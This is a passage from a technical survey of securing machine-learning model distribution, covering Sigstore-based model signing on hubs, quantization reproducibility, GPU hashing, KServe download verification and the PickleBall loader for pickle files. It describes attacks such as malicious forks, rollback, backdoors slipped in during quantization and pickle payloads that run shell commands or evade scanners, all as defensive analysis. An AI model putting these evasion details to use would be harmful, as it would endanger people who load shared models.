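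One of NVIDIA's examples is a 131 GB version of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. NVIDIA's signature proves that the user has the files NVIDIA published. Proving that those files match what Meta released would also require a signature from Meta and a signed account of anything NVIDIA changed.

Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, has tested a different arrangement that requires nothing new from authors. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype that signs models during the normal upload. The hub confirms the uploader's identity to Sigstore, obtains a short-lived certificate, signs the model and stores the signature beside it. It also verifies the signature and displays the result, and users can repeat the check. Access rules restrict who may sign for an organisation.

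A year later, OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), an interview with project leader Mihai Maruseac, described the same steps as part of Kaggle's upload library. He spoke of the work with Kaggle as ongoing and did not say how many of its models are signed.

Both arrangements give the hub a lot of control over what users will accept. NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate from NGC, so someone who took control of NGC could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and a first-time user would see a successful check. Users could detect the switch by comparing the certificate with one kept from an earlier download, or its fingerprint with one from another source. In Kaggle's design, the hub vouches for the uploader, so an attacker who controlled the hub could sign as any user. Those signatures would appear in the public log, but the real users would have to check the log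 to find them.

### Hugging Face and measured adoption

Hugging Face does not appear to verify OMS signatures on upload. In a discussion copied in December 2025, ralphbean said the hub had no feature for signing the files it receives, and the project hoped to work with Hugging Face on one. In July 2026, Maruseac named only NVIDIA and Kaggle as hubs that had adopted OMS, and said the project still needed adoption by hubs, frameworks and other tools. Publishers can still upload a `model.sig` to Hugging Face as an ordinary file, and users can check it after downloading.

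Hugging Face supports an older kind of signature, on Git commits. A signed commit shows who made a set of changes, but a repository can mix signed and unsigned commits, so a user may receive files from both. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, found that only 20.2% of the signatures on Hugging Face were sound. The figure was 50.2% on PyPI, the main Python package site, and 68.5% on Maven Central, which distributes Java packages. It was 100% on Docker Hub, the only one of the four with dedicated signing tools.

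These figures predate OMS, so they don't measure its use, but the study also examined what leads people to sign. Maven Central requires signatures, and nearly every package there has one, whereas signing declined on PyPI after the site gave it less emphasis. Well-known attacks and new security standards had no visible effect. Maintainers who signed once usually continued. If model publishers behave similarly, automatic signing of uploads by Hugging Face would increase adoption more than another publicised attack would.

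Someone also has to check the signatures. Maruseac described automatic verification inside the widely used frameworks PyTorch and JAX as a future possibility. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but that checking the signatures on the way to a model server is still manual.

### Signed claims beyond integrity

Once the tools for signing a manifest exist, people can use them to sign other statements about a model. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argues for this in CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). It describes three kinds of claim, each tied to the identity of whoever makes it:

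- An integrity claim states that a model has a particular digest.
- A provenance claim states which process and inputs produced the model.
- A property claim states a fact about the model, such as its score on a test.

A scan result, signed by the scanner's operator, would fit naturally as a property claim.

CoSAI argues that consumers can't inspect how a model was trained, so they need claims they can trace to an accountable source. Each organisation would decide whose claims it accepts and write that into a policy. The policy could also include rules unrelated to signatures, such as refusing all pickle files. CoSAI recommends checking a model after download and again just before loading it, which shortens the time between check and use.

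A signature doesn't make a claim true. If a publisher signs a false test score, the signature will still verify, and users' only recourse is to trust that publisher less once they find out. CoSAI also says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The group bases its case on reasoning and NVIDIA's experience, and does not measure how much signed claims reduce successful attacks.

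The current OMS format also limits each signature file to one claim. Maruseac expects that a model with a long history could collect tens of these files, so the developers plan to combine them in version 2. They first considered a text file with one signed claim per line, but an attacker could delete a line, for example to hide a failed security test, without invalidating the signatures on the others. A policy that requires a signed pass would be safer than one that only looks for a signed failure, because deleting a required claim makes the check fail.

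### When a model changes: fine-tuning, conversion and quantization

A signature covers exact bytes, so any new version of a model needs a new signature. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, changes the weights. Converting a pickle file to Safetensors can leave every weight unchanged and still produce a different digest. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, which changes both their values and the file.

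CoSAI recommends that whoever makes a derived model sign it and link it to its source. In the three-file example, a company that quantizes the model could sign a claim that its new file came from the model with root digest `e4c2...`. A user would verify the company's signature, read the digest in the claim and check the original publisher's signature on the source. OMS doesn't yet combine such claims in one file, but Maruseac gives quantization as an example of what version 2 should record.

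The link still depends on the word of the company that did the quantizing. It could insert a backdoor, sign the result and name an innocent source. To rule this out, a user or an independent checker would have to repeat the quantization and obtain the same bytes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the process as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantized file and T the conversion. W stands for the original weights, θ for the settings that decide how to store each part of the model, and C for calibration data, which shows which weights matter most. M covers the tokenizer and other non-weight parts. E is the software environment, including the compiler and type of processor.

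The environment matters because the program searches for a scale for each small block of weights. Builds from different compilers can round intermediate results slightly differently, so the program may choose a different scale and write different bytes. Two people can therefore get different digests from the same weights even if neither has tampered with anything.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None of the 198 with usable files recorded enough about the environment for someone to repeat the process from the record alone, partly because GGUF has no field for this information. Only 19 model descriptions named the release of the conversion software.

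Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in the popular 4-bit format they tested. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact storage settings, they reproduced seven of eight files on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on ARM processors. So quantization can be repeatable if publishers record more than they do now. One compiler setting made the results identical on all the systems tested and worsened the model's predictions by only about 0.06%, but the conversion software doesn't use it by default.

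A check that accepts small differences can miss tampering. In these tests, harmless variation was large enough to hide random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, and a carefully targeted change went undetected. Requiring an exact match is safer, but it shows only that nobody tampered with the weights during conversion. If an attacker has already altered the original weights, repeating the conversion will reproduce the harmful model.

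### Hashing weights on the GPU: Sentry

Checking a model every time it loads means hashing all of its files again, which is slow for large models. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a conventional processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. The paper lists the model's size as 8.6 GB, so this is about 0.3 GB per second.

The usual method is slow partly because each step depends on the one before, so it must process the data in order. Sentry instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many of them at once on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. It can combine the hashes in two ways.

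In a Merkle tree, Sentry hashes the block digests in pairs, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and continues until one remains. Changing any block changes this final digest. With lattice hashing, Sentry adds the block digests together:

H = h(1, B₁) + h(2, B₂) + … + h(k, Bₖ)

Here h is an ordinary hash function and Bᵢ is the block at position i. Each digest consists of 32 numbers of 16 bits, which Sentry adds separately, discarding any overflow. Including the position in each hash prevents an attacker from rearranging the blocks. Because addition works in any order, the GPU can add each result as it becomes ready. After a small change to the model, a program can subtract the old block's digest and add the new one instead of hashing everything again.

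Gan and Ghodsi compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU with a 64-core CPU running a Sigstore-style check. The fastest Merkle-tree version was 11 to 269 times faster, depending on the model and hash function. The speedup for SHA-256 was smaller, 1.1 to 30 times across all versions, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Lattice hashing was 5 to 500 times faster than a version they had written for the CPU. They report speedups but not throughput in gigabytes per second.

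The Sigstore baseline hashes the data as a single stream, although OMS can also hash separate files, or pieces of a large file, in parallel. Some of the advantage therefore probably comes from hashing in parallel, which a conventional processor could also do. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, and many current models are far larger.

Sentry checks the weights after they reach GPU memory, so it can detect a change made on disk after an earlier check. But by then, any code in a pickle weights file would already have run, and code in the model repository could have run too. Sentry's model check covers only the weights, so the configuration, tokenizer and Python files still need a file signature that the user verifies before loading.

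### Malicious models with valid signatures

In the malicious fork (S1), the attacker can sign the altered copy under their own name, and the signature will be valid. Verification helps only if the user knows which identity to expect. A "signed" badge without the signer's name could make the fork look safer than an unsigned original.

If an attacker hijacks a trusted account (S2) on a hub that signs during upload, the account may be enough to obtain a valid signature. If the publisher signs with a separate key or login, the attacker must steal that too. Signatures work best against tampering in transit or in a cache (S3), because the attacker can change the files but cannot sign them. The user must still check the copy that the loader will open.

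An insider can also alter a model before anyone signs it. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, note that open hubs don't show whether an uploaded model matches what its creators intended to train. They recommend signing during training and verifying at every later step. This leaves an insider less time to make changes unnoticed, but Google acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training system.

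An attacker can also change files that a signature doesn't cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested this attack against the common practice of signing a model's weights but not its templates and supporting files, and the attack succeeded. It would fail if the publisher signed the complete set of files and the user verified it when running the model, but the study found that this is rare on open hubs.

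OMS covers the whole directory unless someone excludes files, so it can close this gap, but it does not limit what signed code does when it runs.

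## Verifying at the moment of download: KServe

A company that offers a model as a service may start new model servers many times a day as demand rises and falls, with nobody present to run a verification tool. Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines, can start these servers automatically. It runs each program in a container, an isolated environment created from a packaged set of files called a container image. Containers that belong together form a pod, and Kubernetes starts each pod on one of the machines, which are called nodes.

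KServe is a widely used open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes. A user describes the service in a short document, the InferenceService, and gives the model's address in the `storageUri` field. KServe's documentation lists cloud storage buckets, web addresses, Git repositories and Hugging Face among the possible sources.

In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Georgii Kliukovkin, an independent researcher who contributes to KServe, traces how the files get from that address to the server. For a model in a bucket or on a hub, there are four steps:

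1. The user submits the InferenceService. KServe turns it into a pod and adds the storage initializer, a small container that must finish before the model server starts.
2. Kubernetes applies admission control, comparing the pod's description with the cluster's rules.
3. The storage initializer downloads the model into a folder that it shares with the model server, then exits.
4. The model server starts and loads the files.

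Admission control therefore finishes before any of the model arrives. This order causes no problem for ordinary container images, because an image's address can include its digest. Admission control can check the signature on that digest, and the container runtime, the program that fetches and starts images, then delivers only the bytes that match it.

Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, built a check of this kind for container images. Their system admits an image only if the signature is valid for the image's digest, the certificate names a signer on the organisation's list, a public log records the signing, and the log entry was made while the short-lived certificate was valid. It also computes the digest of the fetched image, which stops an attacker from pairing a valid signature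 with a different image.

For a model in a bucket, admission control has only an address such as `s3://models/demo-model`, and the files at that address can change at any time. Even if an admission check verified the signature of the current files, an attacker with access to the bucket could replace them before the storage initializer fetches them. Kliukovkin concludes that only a component that handles the downloaded bytes can close this gap.

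### Four delivery paths

KServe can also serve models packaged as container images that follow the Open Container Initiative (OCI) standards. Their addresses in KServe begin with `oci`. With buckets and hubs included, a model can reach the server by four paths.

| Path | Address | What fetches the bytes | Does the node keep a copy? | Can admission control tie the model to a digest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
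| Modelcar | `oci://` | Container runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Image volume | `oci+native://` | Kubelet, through the container runtime | Yes | Yes |
| OCI download | `oci+fetch://` | Storage initializer | No | No |
| Bucket or hub | `s3://`, `gs://`, `hf://` | Storage initializer | No | No |

With a modelcar, KServe runs the model's image as a container beside the model server, and the server reads the model files from that container. According to KServe's *Announcing* (2024), modelcars became a stable feature in version 0.14, after the developers made the pod fetch the model before starting its main containers.

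An image volume needs no extra container. The kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages each node, pulls the image and attaches it to the model server as a read-only folder. KServe has merged Kliukovkin's code to support image volumes. Kubernetes enables them by default from version 1.35, but an administrator has to turn them on in versions 1.33 and 1.34.

Kliukovkin wrote `oci+fetch://` for clusters that can't use image volumes, and it was still under review in July 2026. The storage initializer downloads the image itself, so the address never appears in the pod's description as an image reference. Although the model has a digest and may have a signature, admission control can check it no more thoroughly than loose files in a bucket.

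Even the two "yes" entries hold only if the address contains a digest. The example in KServe's older modelcar documentation uses the tag `1.0` instead, and the owner of an image can move a tag to different bytes. Nodes that already have an image with that tag keep using their copy, while a new node downloads whatever the tag now refers to, so two servers for the same service could run different models. For image volumes, Kliukovkin adds that current admission tools find the reference only after custom configuration.

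Packaging models as images also speeds up startup when the node already has the image. Kliukovkin measured the time from creating a pod to its first prediction for a 140 GB model. With the image already on the node, an image volume took 11.7 seconds, compared with about 41 minutes for a new download from a bucket. The first fetch took longer with an image, about 76 minutes compared with 39, because the container runtime writes the download to disk and then unpacks it.

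However, somebody has to repackage every model to get this benefit. Kliukovkin says models are usually stored as loose files in buckets and hubs, but he infers this from KServe's documentation and default settings, not from a count of deployments.

### The proposed check in the storage initializer

Kliukovkin's proposal, RFC 5789 (a "request for comments" from the KServe community), would add verification to the storage initializer, the only part of KServe that handles every downloaded byte. KServe already uses the same component to decrypt confidential models inside trusted hardware. The user would add a verification block to the description of the model. With invented field names and values, one for the three-file example from the discussion of signing could look like this:

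```
storageUri:   s3://models/demo-model
verification:
  digest:     e4c2...
  signature:  s3://signatures/demo-model.sig
  signer:     release@example.com
  issuer:     https://login.example.com
  subject:    demo-model, version 2
```

The `digest` line is a digest pin. After the download, the storage initializer recomputes the model's root digest and compares it with the pinned value. This comparison detects both altered files and an address that now leads to another version.

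The remaining lines form a signature policy. The storage initializer would verify an OpenSSF signature and require that it come from the named signer, whose identity the named login service confirmed. Users whose clusters lack internet access could name a key or certificate instead. Unlike a pin, which has to change with every release, a signature policy can accept a new release without an edit to the InferenceService. Users can also combine a policy with a pin.

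Pins work poorly with Hugging Face addresses that name a branch, because the files on a branch change whenever the owner pushes an update. Servers already running would continue, but any new one would download the updated files, fail the check and not start. Kliukovkin lists this as an open question. Naming a fixed commit in the address would prevent these failures, but each new version would then need a manual update.

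A cluster could apply the policy in one of two modes:

- In enforce mode, a failed check stops the pod before the model server starts. The check fails closed, so a missing signature, an unreachable source of trusted keys or a crash in the verifier also stops the pod.
- In warn mode, the pod starts anyway, and KServe records the failure in the service's status, an event and a metric.

Warn mode helps an organisation identify which of its existing models lack signatures. Kliukovkin stresses that it provides no protection, and he intends it only for a limited migration period.

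Administrators would set a default for the cluster and could override it for individual namespaces, divisions of the cluster that usually belong to separate teams. They could then turn on enforcement one team at a time. Only someone with cluster-wide permissions could set an exception, so that a team couldn't weaken its own protection by mistake.

The proposal was still under review in July 2026, and KServe does not appear to have announced its adoption since. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) lists no signature check for models among the changes in the April release. An organisation that doesn't want to wait could build the check itself, because KServe accepts custom storage initializers. A package on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software written in Go, uses this option to look up a model in a registry before downloading it.

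### The cost of hashing 140 GB

Administrators would be tempted to turn off a check that delays every start. Kliukovkin therefore compared three procedures: downloading a model without any check, computing its SHA-256 digest during the download, and computing the digest afterwards by rereading the files.

He ran the tests on a rented cloud machine with eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. The storage server ran on the same machine, which removed variation caused by the internet connection. The test models contained mostly random data and matched the sizes of language models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. Random data is a fair substitute for real weights, which also barely compress. The table gives median times in seconds.

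| Procedure | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download only | 1.4 | 190.3 | 2,220.4 |
| Hash during the download | 2.3 | 190.4 | 2,219.8 |
| Hash after the download | 3.3 | 203.6 | 3,406.8 |

Hashing the 140 GB model during the download changed the total start time by less than 0.1%. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53.4%, lengthening the start from 37 minutes to 57, because the model doesn't fit in memory and the machine had to read all of it from the disk again. The separate pass added only 7% for the 14 GB model, which fits in memory and could be reread quickly. The 2 GB results are of little use for judging the effect of hashing, because the download time varied by more than the time the hash took.

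Hashing during the download adds almost no time because the processor spends most of the download waiting for data. In this test, data arrived at about 63 MB per second. Ordinary hashing ran at around 0.3 GB per second in the Sentry measurements, which suggests that one processor core could keep up with roughly five times the test's download rate. A data centre with much faster storage could exceed that, and hashing would then slow the download unless the storage initializer processed several files at once. Kliukovkin's result is convincing for slow and moderate connections, but he did not test fast ones.

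He also did not measure how long it takes to check the signature. That time doesn't grow with the size of the model, though a check that relies on Sigstore's public services may have to wait for replies over the network. A few extra seconds would hardly matter beside a 37-minute download, but they might for a small model that starts in half a minute. An outage at those services would also stop every new server from starting in a cluster that uses enforce mode.

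The storage initializer ran out of memory on the 140 GB model, and Kubernetes stopped it until Kliukovkin raised the memory limit fourfold. Administrators who plan to download models this large need to raise the limit too, whether or not they verify them.

The test covers the author's own design, and Kliukovkin has published the data and the benchmark program so that others can repeat it.

### Attacks that remain

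The proposal treats the storage server and the network as untrusted. The trusted parts of the system are Kubernetes, the node, the other containers in the pod and anyone allowed to edit the InferenceService. An attacker who can edit the InferenceService can point it at another model and change the verification block to match. Kliukovkin discusses four attacks under these assumptions.

Suppose version 1 of `demo-model` contained a dangerous flaw that the publisher fixed in version 2. An attacker who controls the bucket can restore version 1 with its genuine signature. This is a rollback attack, and a policy that checks only the signer's identity would accept the old files. Kliukovkin proposes that the policy also specify the expected version. This works only if the publisher included a version in the signed statement, and the proposal leaves open how to ensure that a signature is recent.

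Fotiou and colleagues include a freshness test in their rule for container images and write that it prevents the reuse of old signatures. As they define it, however, the test compares the time of the log entry with the validity period of the certificate. Neither changes once the entry is logged, so an image signed correctly a year ago should still pass today. The test catches signatures logged outside the certificate's lifetime, which is a different problem from rollback.

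The same attacker could instead substitute another model from the same publisher, perhaps an experimental one with weaker safeguards. This model would also have a valid signature from the correct signer. To address this, the proposal requires the model's name in the signed statement to match the policy. A digest pin would stop both this attack and the rollback without relying on names or versions, since only one set of files can match it.

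Another weakness is that the storage initializer checks the files only once, although they stay in the shared folder for as long as the pod exists. A malicious container in the same pod, or an operator with permission to run commands there, could alter them after the check. If the model server crashes, even weeks later, Kubernetes restarts it without running the storage initializer again, so the server loads any altered files unchecked.

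The proposal narrows this gap by giving the model server read-only access to the folder, so a compromised server can't rewrite its own model. It doesn't defend against other containers, on the assumption that the cluster's administrators have vetted them. Kliukovkin acknowledges that the gap remains and leaves repeated checks for future work.

KServe can also cache models on selected nodes in advance, and Spolti reports that version 0.18 added caches for individual namespaces. A server might load a cached model long after the download, when an earlier check is little evidence that the files are still intact. If KServe ever saves verification results to avoid repeating the work, Kliukovkin wants it to index them by the model's digest, never by its address, because different files can appear at the same address.

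Finally, an attacker who controls the bucket can delete the signature. In enforce mode, this prevents new servers from starting, which is a denial of service. Kliukovkin openly accepts this consequence of failing closed, because a check that passed unsigned models would be useless against someone able to delete signatures. The drawback seems small, since the same attacker could stop new servers under any verification policy by deleting the model.

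None of these replies helps when a thief signs a malicious model with an approved publisher's stolen login. For container images, Fotiou and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period, so that the cluster accepts an image only after the record of its signing has been in the public log for a set time. An organisation that reviews the log every hour could require a two-hour wait, which would give it time to notice an unexpected entry and block the image. The wait would also delay urgent security fixes. Kliukovkin's design has no such delay, although a later version could add one for models signed through Sigstore.

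### Sigstore's model validation operator

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the model validation operator, an early-stage tool that checks model signatures on Kubernetes. It works with any pod and doesn't require KServe. An administrator creates a ModelValidation resource that gives the location of the model and its signature, and the expected signer. Users then add a particular label to each pod that needs the check.

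When someone creates a pod with this label, the operator adds an init container that runs the OpenSSF tool on the files. The main program starts only if verification succeeds. This is close to enforce mode in the KServe proposal, and both designs check the files only after admission control has accepted the pod.

The operator and KServe's proposed policy differ in how a model comes under the check. The operator checks only pods that have the label, so a user who forgets it gets neither a check nor a warning. Adding the label later has no effect until someone recreates the pod. KServe's policy would instead apply to a whole cluster or namespace. Red Hat's *The Sigstore Admission Controller* says the company's admission controller for container images can also cover entire namespaces.

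The operator also verifies only files in a mounted volume, which is storage that Kubernetes has already attached to the pod. It takes no part in KServe's downloads, so it can't hash the data as it arrives. It therefore has to read a large model again in full, the procedure that added 53.4% in Kliukovkin's test. Kliukovkin notes that the operator also lacks digest pins. It has an experimental mode in which a companion container keeps checking the files after the server starts, which would shorten the check-to-use gap that his design leaves open.

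When Sigstore announced the operator, it was alpha software and supported only one ModelValidation resource per namespace. The developers planned to add support for models packaged as OCI images and to let clusters reject unsigned models at admission. For an OCI image, the operator could verify a signed manifest without downloading the weights.

Red Hat ships the operator with its Trusted Artifact Signer, a commercial product built on Sigstore. For version 1.4, Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Introduction* lists the admission controller for container images as generally available but model signing and verification as a Technology Preview. Red Hat does not recommend such previews for production, as its *Chapter 2. Technology previews* explains. The operator was still a Technology Preview in version 1.4.3, according to Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:50911* (2026), an advisory from 5 August.

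NVIDIA also leaves signature checks outside its serving software. Its packaged model servers, called NIM, automatically check downloaded files against checksums, but users have to verify signatures themselves, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*.

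## Restricting what a model may call while loading: PickleBall

A signed pickle file can still call any function when it is loaded, so a model server that has verified its files still needs a load policy to restrict those calls. Such a policy is hard to write because different models need different functions, and harmless models won't load if the list of permitted functions is too short.

### Pickle on Hugging Face in 2025 and 2026

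Load policies still matter because many model repositories still contain pickle models, despite alternatives such as Safetensors. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded the file formats of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. At the last point, about 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle model. According to *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026), people were downloading such repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month, up from 500 million two years earlier.

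The 2.1 billion downloads overstate how often people load pickle. About 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that also had a Safetensors copy, and the count doesn't show which file people used. Repositories that offered only pickle accounted for the other 400 million or so. The number of popular repositories also grew sevenfold during the study, so the hub's growth accounts for much of the rise.

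In a newer count, Qin and colleagues found pickle models in only 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%. Their count covers repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas the 44.9% covers popular repositories of any age, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure a decline. It does suggest that new publishers choose pickle less often while many people go on using older models. The most popular new pickle model, from OpenAI, still had 7.2 million downloads a month.

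Pickle remains in use because PyTorch's saving function uses it by default, converting a model to another format can fail, and publishers who do convert often leave the old file in place. Even when a large language model is released as Safetensors, people who fine-tune it may add a pickle file. Kellas and colleagues found such files, used to record the training settings, in published fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

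### PyTorch's fixed list

PyTorch's restricted mode, the weights-only loader, has one built-in allowlist for all models. Qin and colleagues document that in version 2.13 it permits a few Python containers, PyTorch's types for numbers and arrays, and the functions that rebuild arrays. This is enough to load a state dict, a table of named weights that PyTorch recommends saving instead of the complete model object.

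If a file requests anything else, loading stops with an error that names the function or class. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the user can then turn off the restricted mode or add the missing item to the list. Users should turn the mode off only if they trust the file's source, and add an item only if they trust that item, but they have to judge this themselves. For old files that contain a complete model object, the document recommends turning the restricted mode off.

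To see how often people face this choice, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle, with no Safetensors copy, and were able to analyse 1,426 of them. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model needed a function or class that the weights-only loader blocks. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Across them, the loader blocked only 36 different functions and classes, many from widely used libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

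Libraries often choose the loading mode for the user. Flair, a library for analysing text, turns off the weights-only loader in its loading function because its models need items that are not on the loader's allowlist. One of these models, `ner-english-fast`, finds names of people and places in English text and has over a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of its imports as suspicious, but Kellas and colleagues cleared the model by reading its pickle instructions and checking them against Flair's source code. An administrator can set an environment variable that forces weights-only loading everywhere, but Flair's models would then fail to load.

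Siddiq and colleagues say that such compatibility problems have kept adoption of the weights-only loader low. A library's developers can reduce these problems by supplying their own list. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* documents a module that registers the safe classes of Megatron Core, a library for training large models, with PyTorch. The module also includes a restricted loader for one kind of checkpoint. But somebody has to write and update each list, and mistakes are common. Applegate and Kellas cite a study that found insecure custom loaders in a quarter of the projects it examined.

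### From library source to load policy

PickleBall automatically generates its list of allowed calls from the source code of the library that made the model. A pickle file normally contains only what Python needs to rebuild one object, and the library defines that object's class. If the class definition gives no reason to call `os.system`, a benign file shouldn't call it. PickleBall therefore doesn't need the model's training code, which publishers rarely release.

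A small invented library, simplified from an example by Kellas and colleagues, shows the method:

```
# toylib
def read_weights(path):
    ...            # reads a file and returns a Tensor

class Tensor:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (read_weights, (self.path,))

class Model:
    def __init__(self, weights: Tensor):
        self.weights = weights
```

The user expects to load a `Model`, so PickleBall puts that class in a queue and works through the queue as follows:

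1. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds the class to the list of permitted imports. The code shows that its `weights` attribute holds a `Tensor`, so `Tensor` joins the queue.
2. `Tensor` does have a `__reduce__` method, which tells pickle to call `read_weights` on loading. PickleBall permits the file to import this function and to call it. The argument is plain text, which a pickle file can store without importing anything.
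3. The queue is empty, and the analysis ends.

The resulting load policy has two parts:

```
may import:   toylib.Model, toylib.read_weights
may call:     toylib.read_weights
```

`Tensor` appears in neither part because a benign file never refers to it directly. The file calls `read_weights`, which creates the tensor. In a real library, PickleBall also follows subclasses and inherited attributes, so the queue can grow to hundreds of classes. PickleBall examines each class only once, so the analysis always finishes.

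### An allowed call and a refused one

The second stage is a modified copy of Python's pickle module that reads the policy and checks each instruction against it. Suppose an attacker takes an honest `toylib` file and adds some instructions of their own:

| Instruction in the file | Result |
|---|---|
| Import `toylib.Model` and create an empty instance | Allowed |
| Import `toylib.read_weights` and call it with `weights.bin` | Allowed |
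| Import `os.system` | The loader supplies a harmless placeholder |
| Call the placeholder with a shell command | Security exception, and the command doesn't run |
| Call `toylib.Model` like a function | Security exception |

The last row shows why the policy separates imports from calls. A benign file only needs pickle to create an empty `Model`, which it can do without running the class's `__init__` method. If a malicious file could call the class, it would run `__init__` with arguments the attacker chose. The loader also prevents files from renaming their imports, because an attacker could otherwise give a forbidden function the name of a permitted one.

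The placeholder helps the system tolerate gaps in the policy. Python lets a program attach almost anything to an object while running, so an analysis of the source code will miss some attributes. The loader stops only when some code tries to use the placeholder, because stopping at every unexpected import would reject many harmless models over unused data. This protection continues after loading, so an attacker can't replace one of the model's methods with a forbidden function and wait for the user to call it.

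PickleBall also drops support for several older pickle features, including extension codes, which let a file refer to a function by number. Qin and colleagues later built two attacks that use extension codes, and the scanner ModelScan missed both.

### Results on 336 models

For the evaluation, Kellas and colleagues collected 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones made with 16 libraries. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to evade scanners. A harmless model passed only if it loaded, performed a task without an exception, and gave the same result as it did under ordinary pickle.

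PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%) and stopped all 84 malicious ones. The table compares it with the weights-only loader and two scanners. One of the scanners, ModelTracer, runs the model and watches for four kinds of request to the operating system.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged (of 84) | Harmless models stopped or flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 |
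| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| Weights-only loader | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

ModelTracer missed so many because it ignores file reads and writes. Five of ModelScan's nine misses used functions that weren't on its list of dangerous functions, and three fetched another payload while loading. Attackers can't exploit such gaps in a loader that permits only listed functions, because it blocks anything its developers didn't think of.

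The perfect score against malicious models calls for some caution. Qin and colleagues inspected one of the 84 models in a sandbox and found it harmless, which leaves 83. More importantly, the files relied on functions such as `eval` and `os.system`, which no model library in the test needs for loading. The much simpler weights-only loader also stopped all of them. The result is good evidence that a list of permitted functions stops the malware found so far, but nobody had designed these files to attack PickleBall.

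What PickleBall adds is therefore the harmless models it can load, and that gain comes from four libraries:

| Library | Use | Models | Weights-only loader | PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | Text analysis | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | Speech analysis | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | Object detection | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | Object detection | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | Speech synthesis | 8 | 8 | 6 |
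| Eleven others | Various | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PickleBall loads nearly every Flair model under a restriction, while PyTorch's default weights-only loader loads none. For users of the other eleven libraries, PickleBall has no advantage over that default. The overall figure of 79.8% depends heavily on the mix of models. If each library counts equally, PickleBall averages 87.7% and the weights-only loader averages 75.0%.

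Kellas and colleagues report that PickleBall loaded models 2.62% more slowly on average than the version of pickle written in Python. The median slowdown was 1.75%, or 0.42 milliseconds. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, as Applegate and Kellas explain, so users would see a larger percentage slowdown. The added time should still be small, because the median figures imply that a typical load spends only about 25 milliseconds in pickle. Generating a policy took between 9 and 30 seconds on a laptop and is necessary only when the library changes.

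### Why harmless models fail

YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues attribute these to inconsistent names. For example, a policy may permit `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, while the model file uses the name `models.common.Conv` for the same class. Qin and colleagues point instead to functions such as `getattr`, which YOLO models use to rebuild the part of the network that detects objects.

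Both explanations could apply to the same model, but they require different fixes. Changing PickleBall to recognize that two names refer to one class would carry little risk. Permitting `getattr` would be dangerous, because it fetches any part of an object by name and could give a file access to functions that the policy leaves out. If many YOLO models do need `getattr`, the loader would also have to check how a file uses each function, as Qin and colleagues' scanner does.

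The other seven failures have three causes:

- **Data added after the model was created.** Flair and PyAnnote let users attach training records to a finished model, and the class definition doesn't mention them. One Flair model and three PyAnnote models tried to use such a record during loading.
- **A second pickle file.** Two MeloTTS models loaded correctly, but the library then opened another pickle file while producing speech, and that file called a forbidden function.
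- **An old version of the library.** One PyAnnote model needed a class that the current library keeps only for compatibility. Nothing else in the code refers to it, so the analysis left it out.

Placeholders prevented further failures of the first kind. Twelve Flair models, for example, contained training records that the policy didn't cover, but they worked because nothing used those records. To check that such models worked correctly, Kellas and colleagues took the ones that had loaded from Flair, PyAnnote and the two YOLO libraries and ran them on large collections of text, speech and images. The results matched those under ordinary pickle, and no model used a placeholder. These tests covered only the normal use of a finished model. The missing records can include data about the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, so someone who continues training a model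 might still encounter a placeholder.

### What an attacker can do with permitted functions

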